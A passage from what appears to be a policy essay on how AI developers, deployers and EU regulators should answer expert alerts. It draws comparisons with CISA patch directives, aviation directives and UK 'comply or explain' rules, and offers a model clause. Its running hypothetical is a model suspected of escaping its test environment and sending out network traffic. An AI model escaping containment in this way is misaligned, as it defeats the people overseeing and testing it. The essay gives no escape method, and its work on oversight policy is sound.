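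This judgement comes from politicians who want American companies to have an American alternative, and the comparison may exaggerate the difficulty, since replacing a model doesn't involve removing equipment from masts. A company that uses an unmodified model for simple tasks may be able to switch within days, though one that has trained a copy on its own records must also train and test the replacement. The chairmen's point about tracing is stronger, and it applies equally to open models from Europe or the United States. One group of the committees' recommendations is titled "Know What Is Running", and a deployer would have to know which models it is running before it could answer any alert.

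Some users would never answer an alert. The chairmen write that somebody could strip the safeguards from one recent Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A duty on deployers to answer alerts would not stop a criminal from using a copy without safeguards.

### Fixing software flaws by a date

Some software users already have to do more than answer. In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a public catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. CISA's directive *BOD 22-01* required federal civilian agencies to fix each flaw by a deadline, usually three weeks. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) explains that CISA listed a flaw only if it had evidence of attacks and a remedy was available. The researchers' suspicion would meet neither condition, because they have no evidence that anyone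 is exploiting the fault and there is nothing yet for the hospital to install.

Edwards used data from Bitsight, a security company that scans the internet for vulnerable systems. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. But listed flaws also tend to be more severe, and for flaws of medium severity the listing made almost no difference.

Organisations fixed only 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline. Federal agencies, the only ones that had to meet it, fixed 53.6% of critical flaws with a one-week deadline on time, while other organisations fixed 34.2%. In CISA's own figures, the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, according to The Record, and by 31% at local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to SecurityWeek.

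Federal agencies differ from other organisations, so neither comparison proves that the directive caused the gap. But government bodies in general don't seem to be especially quick. When Edwards counted state and local governments together with federal agencies, the combined group was among the slower ones. The directive therefore probably helped, although SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that it set no penalty for missing a deadline. CISA could also see unfixed flaws at 102 agencies in real time, according to an official quoted by The Record. The AI Office can't see in this way how hospitals and banks have set up their models.

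Even a binding deadline left many flaws open. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, still needed to install security patches more consistently across its facilities, according to the VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In a wider study of more than 13,000 organisations, the telecoms company Verizon found that they had fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reports. They also had more listed flaws to deal with. Deployers who received too many AI alerts would probably fall behind too.

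CISA changed the rules in June 2026. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the system over the internet?
- Are attackers known to be exploiting the flaw?
- Can they automate the whole attack?
- Would they gain total control of the system?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws were that urgent, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to comply with the new timetable, so it is too early to measure the results. In late October, CISA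 had already given agencies until 29 October to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

CISA answers the last three questions itself and leaves only the first to the agency. AI alerts could divide the work in the same way. The hospital only needs to determine whether its own copy or product runs long programming tasks and can reach the internet, not whether the model can escape from a test environment.

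A duty on users can also put pressure on their suppliers. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, is making suppliers adopt matching rules by the same December date (FedRAMP, 2026). If hospitals had to answer alerts, they would probably ask for contracts that required their suppliers to help.

### Grounding aircraft until the work is done

Aircraft operators have even less choice. When an aviation regulator finds an unsafe condition likely to affect other aircraft of the same type, it can issue an airworthiness directive. The directive specifies the aircraft, the work and the deadline. Under US rules, an airline that hasn't done the work commits a new violation every time it flies the aircraft. EU rules also require operators to carry out the directives that apply to their aircraft. An operator may propose another way to make the aircraft safe, but the regulator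 has to approve it.

These directives can work quickly. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 suddenly lost altitude on a flight to New Jersey, and several passengers were injured. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. On 28 November the EU's aviation regulator issued an emergency directive that affected about 6,000 aircraft. By 1 December, according to Airbus, fewer than 100 still needed the work. The work was quick because most aircraft only needed different software, which took a few hours to install. Airlines also knew exactly which aircraft they had, whereas a hospital may not know which model its letter-drafting tool uses.

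Long-run compliance also seems to be high. In 2008, after Southwest Airlines had flown 46 aircraft without a required inspection, the US regulator audited other airlines and found that they had complied with about 98% of the directives it sampled. That April, American Airlines cancelled more than 3,000 flights to redo wiring work that didn't exactly match a directive. The cancellations badly disrupted passengers' travel for what may have been a small gain in safety.

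A directive can also require the wrong action, and then strict compliance by users won't fix the problem. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US regulator gave airlines three days to add new instructions to their flight manuals. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March.

In both systems, experts find the fault and a public authority issues the binding instruction. Security researchers report flaws, but CISA decides what goes into its catalogue. An accident investigator can recommend a repair, but only the aviation regulator can order it. For AI, the Scientific Panel would warn the AI Office, and a public authority would then decide what deployers must do. The AI Office couldn't issue such an order on its own under the present rules, because its powers over general-purpose models apply to developers, and national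 authorities supervise most deployers.

### What the AI Act will ask of deployers

Article 26 of the AI Act sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

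The duty to suspend is stronger than a duty to answer, and an expert alert might well trigger it by giving a deployer reason for concern. But the deployer would first have to hear of the alert, and the Act does not require anyone to send the deployer a copy.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review explains that the first date covers a bank that uses AI to assess credit, while the second covers a hospital that uses a medical device with AI built in. Systems on the market before these dates may be exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

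Even then, Article 26 will probably not cover most uses of a general-purpose model, because coverage depends on the system's purpose. None of the uses in the invented case seems to qualify. Drafting routine letters, writing ordinary code and answering an airline's customers are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if the underlying model has systemic risk. The same bank could therefore have to suspend its credit-scoring system but not have to answer anyone about a coding tool that runs on the same model.

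From December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. Uuk reports that they must send the results to the market surveillance authority. These results could give authorities a list of some important users to contact after an alert, though the requirement would not cover the bank's coding tool.

### A hospital, a bank and a small software firm

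Suppose the developer also publishes the model's weights. A software firm with eight employees downloads a copy, adapts it and builds the tool that answers the airline's customers. The firm also lets its copy write and test new features overnight. The hospital and the bank still use the version on the developer's servers.

| | Hospital | Bank | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Drafts letters | Writes and runs code | Answers customers; writes and runs code |
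| Likely exposure to the suspected fault | Low | High | High |
| What it can do now | Limit the tool's access to records | Stop unattended programming tasks | Cut off its copy's internet access |
| What it needs to be told | Whether its product contains the model, and whether letter-drafting is affected | Which tasks and versions are affected, and what to look for in its network logs | Whether adapted copies are affected, and where to get a repaired version |
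| When the developer has a repair | It arrives automatically | It arrives automatically | The firm must install it and redo its own changes |

The hospital seems the most important of the three, but it has the least to do, and changing nothing may even be best for patients. The bank has the staff to act, and EU financial rules already require it to keep a register of its technology suppliers, so it could quickly find out whether the alert affects it. The software firm is in the hardest position because nobody else can repair its copy, the developer may not know it exists, and the firm's eight employees may not include a security specialist.

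A uniform duty would require all three to reply. If the model has 20,000 deployers and an official needs 15 minutes to read each reply, reading them all would take 5,000 hours, or 625 working days. That is about 8% of a year's work for the AI Office's safety unit. Officials would spend much of that time reading about routine uses, such as hospitals using the model for letters.

A tiered duty would notify all deployers but require a reply only from critical ones. If 2% of deployers were critical, the Office could read their answers in less than 13 working days. It would also be more likely to notice the bank that had found strange traffic in its logs. The hospital would receive a short notice in plain language and would not have to reply. Since a notice to 20,000 organisations is effectively public, it should describe the precaution without explaining how to exploit the fault.

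It would be better for the law to define critical users by what they do with the model than by their size or sector. Using size or sector would require the hospital to reply but not the software firm, when this alert calls for the opposite. For the suspected escape, critical users would be those who let the model run code unattended with an internet connection. The hospital could be critical for a different alert, for example if it used the model to sort emergency patients and experts suspected that the model gave dangerous medical advice.

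Deployers would have to work out which tier they belong in, and some would get it wrong or choose not to check. The software firm might never receive the notice. Websites that distribute weights could ask for a contact address before each download, which would be an easy way to reach some small firms. It wouldn't reach anyone who got a copy from somebody else, and a public notice may be their only warning.

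## What would a duty to respond have to contain?

The law would have to specify who answers, what counts as an answer, when the answer is due and who decides whether it is good enough. Otherwise, an empty reply would satisfy the duty to respond.

### The parts of the duty

A named person at the addressee must be responsible for the reply and have the authority to act on the alert. The panel already has to include the developer's point of contact in a qualified alert, but that may be a lawyer who can only forward it. Without a responsible person, the security team can assume that the research team is dealing with the three odd runs, while the research team assumes that the security team is.

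The experts have to ask for something specific, such as a retest of the version now on sale and a copy of the network records. The ESRB also has its drafters prepare a reply form, so that unanswered questions are easy to see.

A friendly request may not get a fuller answer. *The Tone from Above* (Van Duin, Dekker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the Dutch financial markets regulator, which sends about 7,000 financial intermediaries a compulsory questionnaire every year. Some firms received letters that offered help and stressed shared goals, and others received stricter ones. The researchers had predicted that the supportive letters would improve the answers, but the answers got worse, except from firms with a long-term outlook. Firms filling in a yearly form are not much like an AI developer under suspicion, but the result is a reason to keep the request plain.

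The duty needs one deadline for acknowledging the alert and another for answering it. Without a deadline for acknowledgment, the experts may wait weeks before learning that their message went to a mailbox nobody checks. They may also receive a reference number and never get an answer if only the acknowledgment has a deadline.

The addressee should then have to give one of four answers: accept, accept in part, reject, or ask for more evidence. Otherwise it can welcome the alert without deciding anything. An addressee could stall by asking for more evidence, so the law should let it ask only once and require it to state what evidence it lacks and how that evidence could change its decision.

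The reasons given in a response have to deal with the evidence in the alert. British company law offers some experience in telling good reasons from bad ones, because listed companies must follow the detailed provisions of a corporate governance code or explain why they haven't. Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, counted an explanation as good if it contained specific, checkable facts about the company. Reuters failed this test in 1999 when it explained that it had not named a senior independent director "because it considers such an appointment to be unnecessary at present". BBA passed by explaining that three directors had joined within the past year and that the board needed time to settle before choosing a senior independent director.

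The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which is responsible for the code, has since published a fuller test. According to Flockhart (2026), in *Corporate Reporting*, a company should give an understandable and persuasive explanation that covers the background, a convincing rationale, the risks and what it has done about them, and whether and when it intends to comply. Most of this would suit a response to an alert, but a developer would also have to give its evidence, because it may not yet know why its model sent traffic out of a sealed environment in the way that a company knows why it has not appointed a director.

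The addressee also has to say what precautions it is taking in the meantime. If the duty leaves this out, the developer can meet every deadline while the model keeps running long programming tasks for the bank. A precaution should be easy to reverse, because the experts may be wrong.

Someone other than the addressee has to judge the reply. Otherwise a bland reply will end the matter, as it usually does with coroners' reports. The ESRB's assessors write down which grade each kind of action or inaction will earn before they grade anyone. Doing the same for AI alerts would make it harder for a judge to be stricter with an unpopular company. But the ESRB also averages its grades, which would be a mistake here. In a worked example in its handbook, an addressee falls well short on one of seven sub-recommendations and only half meets another, but is still graded "largely compliant" because its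 weighted average is 0.78 out of 1. Each part of a reply to an AI alert should have to pass separately, so that a developer can't make up for taking no precautions by describing its test set-up well.

Finally, the duty needs a rule for closing the case. Without one, a mistaken alert could stay open for years, or the developer could declare the case closed as soon as it had promised a repair. The European Commission's regulation provides for closing a qualified alert but has no rule for reopening one. A better rule would close the case when there is evidence that the promised work is finished or that the suspicion was wrong, and reopen it if the same fault appears in a later version.

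### Different answers from different addressees

A regulator has to explain how it used its discretion. The AI Office would say what it examined, whether it checked the developer's account, and why it did or did not open an investigation. It could also answer that other cases were more urgent.

The developer could not use its engineers' workload as an excuse, because that has no bearing on whether its model escaped. It would have to provide technical evidence, such as logs, test results and the exact version it tested, and, if something is wrong, a plan with dates for fixing it.

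Most deployers could supply neither. The bank would report only what it had limited or stopped, when it did so, and whether it found anything unusual in its own network logs, perhaps in two sentences. A deployer that doesn't use the model in the risky way should be able to say so in one sentence. The ESRB likewise accepts an explanation as sufficient if it says that the risk does not affect the addressee.

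### Days or weeks?

Addressees in other fields often get 45 to 90 days to answer. That is too long for AI models, which the leading developers were releasing only weeks apart in 2026. A developer with 90 days could replace the suspected model and then truthfully answer that it no longer sells that model, even if the new version had the same fault. The duty should extend to later versions unless the developer shows that the fault is gone.

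A single deadline for every alert would also be awkward. A suspected escape may need an answer within days, but a developer may need weeks just to design a fair test of whether a model's medical advice gradually gets worse in long conversations. The periods below are a proposal for comparison. Each runs from the day the addressee receives the alert unless the table gives another starting point.

| | Urgent track | Ordinary track |
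|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 1 day | 1 week |
| Precautions, or reasons for taking none | 3 days | 1 week |
| Full reply | 10 days | 4 weeks |
| Verdict on the reply | 5 days after the reply | 2 weeks after the reply |
| Main cost | Rushed work and needless interruptions | Longer exposure to a real fault |

The urgent track demands a lot of staff time from a small developer. The earlier estimate for checking the three runs was 40 working days. Ten calendar days contain about seven working days, so the developer would need six engineers at once, or a fifth of the staff at a firm of thirty. People in a hurry also make mistakes, and a badly configured test may leave the bank without its programming tool for a week.

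Waiting can also cause harm. Suppose customers give the model 1,000 long programming tasks a day and it escapes in 1.5% of them, the rate suggested by three escapes in two hundred runs. That makes 15 escapes a day, which adds up to 150 after ten days, 420 after four weeks and 1,350 after 90 days. If a precaution stops the escapes at the end of the third day, the total is 45, however long the full reply takes. The real rate may be zero, and few precautions work perfectly, but the deadline for precautions matters more than the deadline for the reply.

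When the panel marks an alert urgent, it should have to state what harm could occur within the four weeks of the ordinary track, because developers would answer every alert badly if all of them were urgent. The developer could ask the AI Office to move an alert to the ordinary track, but would have to keep to the urgent deadlines until the Office agreed. A reply on day ten would reach the Office a few days before its two-week decision on a complete qualified alert.

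### Keeping the answer confidential

A good technical reply may contain trade secrets, and if the researchers are right, it may also explain how to get the model out of its test environment. A developer that had to publish the whole reply would leave out the most useful parts. But if everything stayed private, the hospital and the bank would not know whether the developer had answered.

A better rule would require a full private answer and a short public summary. The summary would identify the model and give the developer's decision, its main reasons, its precautions and the judge's verdict. It could leave out the logs and the method of escape. The developer would draft it, but the judge should decide what may be withheld, because a company can easily come to see any embarrassing information as a trade secret. If even the summary would help an attacker, publication could wait until the repair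 is available.

Research on American company accounts offers some support for publishing part of an exchange. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that it would publish its correspondence with companies about their filings. Duro, Heese and Ormazábal studied 11,215 of these reviews (IESE Business School, *The supervision of listed companies*, 2018). After the change, investors responded to companies' earnings announcements as though they found them more credible. But the SEC's letters tended to become shorter and cover fewer topics, even though more staff worked on them. The researchers could not establish whether publication had made the SEC more diligent. Their findings suggest that publicity can make companies more careful, but that officials may write less when they expect the public to read it.

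A duty to respond would also need rules for private replies. When the AI Office obtains a developer's records for the panel, the European Commission's regulation allows only the rapporteur and two other members working on the task to read them, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first declare what the records are for and describe how the group will protect them. The same arrangement could apply to private replies, but at least 28 of the members who voted for the alert would then have to trust three colleagues' account of the reply.

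### A model clause

The clause below could apply to any addressee. In it, "assessor" means whoever judges the reply. The AI Office could assess a developer's reply, because it can demand the records, and the panel members who prepared the alert could advise it. If the reply comes from the AI Office, the panel or another body outside the Office would have to assess it.

> 1. The addressee of an expert alert shall acknowledge it within one day if it is urgent, or within one week if it is not, and shall name a person with authority to decide on the reply.
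> 2. Within three days of receiving an urgent alert, or one week of receiving any other, the addressee shall take proportionate precautions or explain why it has taken none. A precaution is not an admission of fault.
> 3. Within ten days of receiving an urgent alert, or four weeks of receiving any other, the addressee shall accept, accept in part or reject each request in the alert. It may instead ask once for further evidence, stating what it needs and why. It shall then decide within five days of receiving that evidence, or two weeks if the alert is not urgent, and shall keep its precautions in place until then.
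> 4. The reply shall address the facts in the alert, include the evidence or other grounds for the decision, and give a date for each promised action.
> 5. The addressee shall send the assessor the full reply and a summary for publication. With the assessor's consent, the summary may omit trade secrets and details that would help anyone exploit a weakness.
> 6. Within five days of receiving a reply to an urgent alert, or two weeks for any other, the assessor shall decide, with reasons, whether the addressee has met each requirement of paragraphs 1 to 5.
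> 7. The assessor shall close the case when evidence shows that the addressee has completed the promised actions or that the suspicion was wrong. It shall reopen the case if the suspected fault appears in a later version.

### Two replies about the three odd runs

Suppose the clause is in force and the panel sends the developer an urgent alert on 1 March 2027. The panel asks the developer to repeat the two hundred tasks with outside observers and to suspend all programming tasks until the results are in. The developer's reply is due on 11 March and might be either of these.

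| Line | Inadequate reply | Adequate reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who answers | "The Safety Team" | "Karen Holt, head of model security. I have the authority to suspend the model." |
| 2. Decision | "We welcome the panel's valuable contribution." | "We accept the request for a retest. We accept the suspension in part." |
| 3. Evidence | "A faulty monitoring tool produced the traffic." | "The researchers used a monitoring tool that we supply. Its records show that it produced the traffic in two of the three runs. We cannot explain the third." |
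| 4. Precautions | "Customers can continue to use the model with confidence." | "On 3 March we stopped unattended programming tasks on our servers. Supervised tasks continue, because a person approves each internet connection." |
| 5. Next steps | "We are always improving our safeguards." | "By 25 March we will run six hundred tasks on the version now on sale, with two outside observers. We will treat any unexplained connection as confirming the alert." |
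| 6. Attachments | None | The tool's records for all two hundred runs, the test settings and the version numbers |

From the first line, the experts learn whom to call and whether she can act. The inadequate reply on the second line is polite but doesn't make clear whether the developer will repeat the tests. Holt refuses part of one request, which is acceptable because she gives her reason on the fourth line.

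The third line of the inadequate reply might be true. If the tool's records showed that it had produced the traffic in all three runs, the developer could adequately answer the alert by rejecting it in a short letter with the records attached. Without the records, the assessor would have to take the developer's word. Holt's version is less reassuring but more useful, because it leaves a single run to investigate.

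The bank can plan because the fourth line states which tasks have stopped and when. The hospital can see that its letters are unaffected. In the inadequate reply, the developer tells both to carry on before anyone has ruled out an escape.

Holt offers six hundred runs on the fifth line, although the panel asked for two hundred. If the model escapes in 1.5% of runs, and the runs are independent, two hundred repetitions have about a 5% chance of showing no escapes. But the tool accounts for two of the three odd runs, and the remaining one suggests a rate nearer 0.5%. At that rate, two hundred repetitions would miss a real fault about 37% of the time, while six hundred would miss it about 5% of the time. Holt also decides beforehand what will count as confirmation, which makes it harder for the developer to explain away an inconvenient result.

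The assessor can use the attachments to check the third line without having to trust anyone. The public summary would omit the attachments but could include the rest of Holt's reply almost unchanged.

### Will the replies become boilerplate?

Companies could learn to fill in every line of such a reply while disclosing little. The British experience with "comply or explain" gives good reason to expect this. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues studied 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found no explanation for 17% of departures from the code. Companies that did explain often repeated the same poor explanation every year until they complied.

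Explanations did not clearly improve afterwards. Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, compared explanations from Britain's 350 largest listed companies in 2004/5 and 2011/12. The average explanation grew from 74 to 87 words, but the share of non-complying companies that gave no specific reason rose from 55% to 60%. About a quarter gave an inadequate explanation or none. Plagiarism software found little sign that companies copied one another's reasons for letting the same person chair the board and run the company. Most of the overlap came from the wording of the code, so vagueness seems to have been a bigger problem than copying.

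Companies may also avoid explaining by claiming to comply. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) reports that the number of companies disclosing at least one departure had fallen from 73 in 2022 to 25. Many companies may have improved their governance. But the FRC had already complained in *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) that too many companies were striving to declare strict compliance, and Flockhart mentions concerns that some report full compliance when they have departed from the code. A developer could similarly "accept" every request in an alert because acceptance attracts fewer questions than refusal. The assessor should therefore check acceptances as carefully as refusals.

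This is a poor record, but it comes from a system in which no regulator judges the explanations. Keay (2014) points out in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes* that the British system leaves judging them to shareholders and the market. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that shareholders seemed indifferent to the quality of explanations, even though better ones would have helped them choose better investments. Whoever reads the reply to an alert would have a stronger reason to care, and under the clause could find the reply inadequate.

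Some evidence suggests that an outside judge helps. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* examined the sections of American annual reports in which companies warn investors about risks. After the SEC commented on the warnings of an industry's leading company, other companies in the industry that had received no letter wrote more specific warnings the following year. If AI developers behaved similarly, a well-reasoned finding that one developer's reply was inadequate could also improve the next developer's reply.

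But judges can also encourage poor warnings. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate? (2018)* found that American judges were less likely to fault warnings of this kind when they were long and unspecific, and that the SEC was less likely to comment on standardised wording. One judge who found Motorola's warnings sufficient noted that they ran to more than eight pages. Another court approved a company's wording because it was almost identical to wording an appeals court had already accepted.

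The FRC raised a related objection in 2011, when the EU was considering regulatory oversight of explanations. *UK regulator endorses comply or explain* (2011) reports its concern that companies would be tempted to ask the regulator in advance whether an explanation was acceptable. The FRC would accept a narrower role for the regulator, in which shareholders would first ask the company for a better explanation and then refer only clearly inadequate ones. That limit would save an assessor time, but it would also let through false acceptances and well-written evasions, the replies that most need checking.

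Advance consultation would do less harm with an alert. An assessor can compare Holt's reply with the runs described in the alert and with the tool's records, while the judges who read Motorola's warnings had nothing equivalent. If a developer asked the AI Office whether its test records were sufficient, the Office might learn about a missing log a week earlier. The danger lies in approving wording. If the Office accepted "a faulty monitoring tool produced the traffic" without the records, other developers' lawyers would soon use the same sentence.

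## What should follow a poor answer, and how sure must the experts be?

Suppose the developer replies that a faulty monitoring tool produced the unusual traffic, and attaches no records. Under the model clause, the assessor would find the reply inadequate, but the developer would face no consequences and could send the same reply next time.

Silence, evasion and lying need different consequences. It is easy to check whether a developer replied by the deadline, so the penalty for silence can be almost automatic. Deciding that a reply is evasive takes judgement, and the developer should be able to dispute that decision. Lying is the most serious of the three, because the AI Office may believe the lie and leave a dangerous model on sale, but proving it takes an investigation.

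### Seven consequences compared

| Consequence | Addressees it suits | Safeguards it needs | How it could misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Regulators; developers with customers to lose | Advance notice; the addressee's own account alongside | Helps attackers; alarms customers over a mistake |
| Referral to a parliament | Regulators | Closed sessions for secrets | Parties argue about regulation, not the model |
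| Automatic assessment | Developers | A clear trigger; limits on scope | Uses up the AI Office's staff |
| Presumption of systemic risk | Developers of models without that status | A chance to rebut it | Burdens a small firm that missed a deadline |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Developers and firms that resell their models | A time limit; a way back | A public hospital loses a useful tool |
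| Temporary restriction | Developers; critical deployers | Evidence of serious harm; an expiry date; a quick appeal | Stops harmless uses; misses downloaded copies |
| Fines | Developers | A hearing; proof of intent or negligence; an appeal | Lawyers write the replies; a rich company pays and carries on |

Publication is quick and takes few resources, and the ESRB's rules show how to do it fairly. Before the ESRB publishes a warning, it must tell the addressee, and tell the Council early enough for the Council to react. The European Parliament and Council's regulation then lets the addressee publish its own reasoning.

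Referral to a parliament suits the AI Office best, because fining it would only move public money around and it has no contracts to lose. The referral can be confidential. The ESRB's chair already meets the heads of the European Parliament's economic committee behind closed doors at least twice a year. The AI Office could explain to members of a similar committee, also in private, why it closed an alert, so that the public doesn't learn how to exploit the flaw.

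Under an automatic assessment rule, the AI Office would have to evaluate the model whenever a developer failed to reply properly. Deciding whether a deadline was missed takes little discretion, so this trigger should fit more easily with EU limits on delegation than a vote by the panel would. On the earlier estimate of 240 working days per investigation, twenty alerts a year with ten poor replies would take up 30% of the safety unit's time. A developer might also reply poorly because it would rather face an assessment next year than answer frankly now.

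Presuming that a model poses systemic risk because its developer did not answer is harder to justify, since silence does not show what the model can do. A firm of thirty people may have been short of engineers. The presumption would change nothing for a model already classed as posing systemic risk, because its developer already has the extra duties listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It would mostly affect smaller developers, who are the most likely to miss deadlines even though they are the least likely to have dangerous models.

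Exclusion from public contracts would matter to a developer that sells to hospitals and ministries. EU procurement law already lets a supplier excluded for misconduct return if it shows that it has corrected the problem, and a developer that finally sends its records should be able to return the same way. Existing contracts are a harder case, because if a hospital had to cancel its own, patients would bear part of the penalty.

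A temporary restriction should cover only the uses that the suspicion concerns. For the three odd runs, it would cover unattended programming tasks but not letter writing. It should also lapse after perhaps two weeks unless the AI Office renews it with reasons.

Fines are a better response to lies than to weak arguments. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lists the conduct that the Commission can fine. Ignoring an alert is not in itself on the list, but giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information is, and the AI Office can put the alert's questions into such a request. The largest fine is normally 3% of worldwide turnover, so if suspending the model would cost the developer €500 million, even the largest fine would be cheaper for any company with a turnover below about €16.7 billion.

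### An ignored alert in court

A developer that avoids all seven may still have to explain itself to a judge. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026, which *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. A model already on sale by then stays under the older rules, but a substantial update can make it count as a new product.

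Software counts as a product under the directive, even when it runs on the developer's servers. The recitals, which explain the directive's articles, name providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A general-purpose model inside another firm's product would probably be a component, and the maker of a defective component can also be liable.

Suppose the developer sends its empty reply in March 2027. In April, the model escapes while working for the bank and wipes a stranger's family photos from her home computer. She has no backup and sues the developer.

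She first has to get evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, which a published alert would help her do, the court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it has. The order could cover the test records and the developer's letters to the panel, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume that the model was defective.

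Otherwise she has to prove a defect, meaning the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Under the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product it designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. The court must also consider recalls and similar steps by authorities, though these alone create no presumption of a defect. An alert comes from advisers, so it can hardly count for more than a recall. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works inside.

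The developer might plead that nobody could have discovered the fault. The directive judges that defence by the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, regardless of what the developer knew. This includes knowledge that emerges while the developer can still update the model, so the developer gains nothing by ignoring the alert. It would also struggle to call the fault undiscoverable when researchers without access to its records had already found signs of it. Warning its customers would not protect the developer either, because a warning does not make a defective product safe.

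Repairing the model would have been legally safer for the developer than leaving it alone. A manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary safety update can lose one of its defences, and releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

The directive leaves out many victims of a runaway model. Only individuals can claim, so neither the bank nor Hugging Face could recover its losses this way. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and damage to data that they don't use for work at all. A manufacturer is also exempt if it neither put the product on the market nor brought it into service, so the directive probably wouldn't cover an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents have intensified the debate about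 harm during testing.

Companies in the bank's position would have to rely on national negligence laws, where the developer's actual knowledge matters much more. A dated alert proves that the developer knew of a suspicion, but not that it knew of a defect. A court would then ask what a careful company would have done, and repeating two hundred tasks does not seem like much to expect.

The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president are now divided over liability rules. Socialist members of the European Parliament want the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a new law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right answers that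 the AI Act is already a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided.

Liability gives developers a reason to take alerts seriously, but it may also make their replies less candid. In the adequate reply, Karen Holt wrote that "we cannot explain" the third run. The stranger's lawyer would want to quote that sentence in court, and Holt's own lawyers might have deleted it. Making replies inadmissible would remove the problem, but it would also hide the best record of what the developer knew. A better compromise is to apply the directive's rule on recalls, so that a court could consider the reply but would not presume a defect because of either the alert or the reply.

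Some laws also give companies a reason not to look for problems. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of becoming aware that attackers are exploiting it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A company can delay the start of those 24 hours by not looking, but this becomes difficult to defend once it has received an alert describing the odd traffic.

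### How likely must the danger be?

The AI Act requires more evidence for some measures than for others. The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect a risk. Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article doesn't require such concern for a request to restrict or recall a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate".

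A simple calculation shows why the evidence should rise with the consequence. Let p be the chance that the alert is right, L the loss if it is right and nobody acts, r the share of that loss that action prevents, and C the cost of acting. Without action, the expected loss is pL. Action reduces it by prL but costs C whether or not the alert is right. It therefore pays when prL is greater than C, or

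p > C / (rL).

This is similar to the test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a defendant is negligent for failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose the loss would be €5 billion and action would prevent half of it. All the figures here are invented.

| Action | Cost | Pays if the chance of danger is above |
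|---|---|---|
| Written reply | €200,000 | 0.008% |
| Evaluation by the AI Office | €5 million | 0.2% |
| Blocking unattended programming tasks | €50 million | 2% |
| Suspending the model | €500 million | 20% |

The first two rows overstate the benefit of the cheaper actions, because a letter does not itself stop a model from escaping and helps only if it leads somebody to act. If a reply prevented 1% of the loss instead of half, the threshold would rise to 0.4%. That is still very low, and a suspicion from 31 experts would presumably meet it, whereas suspension requires something closer to real evidence.

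### Seven alerts in ten could be false alarms

Even when experts are good at spotting dangerous models, most of their alerts can be wrong if such models are rare. Suppose they examine 1,000 models, 50 of which are dangerous. They flag 80% of the dangerous ones, which makes 40 correct alerts. They also flag 10% of the 950 safe ones, which makes 95 false alarms. Only about 30% of the 135 alerts are correct.

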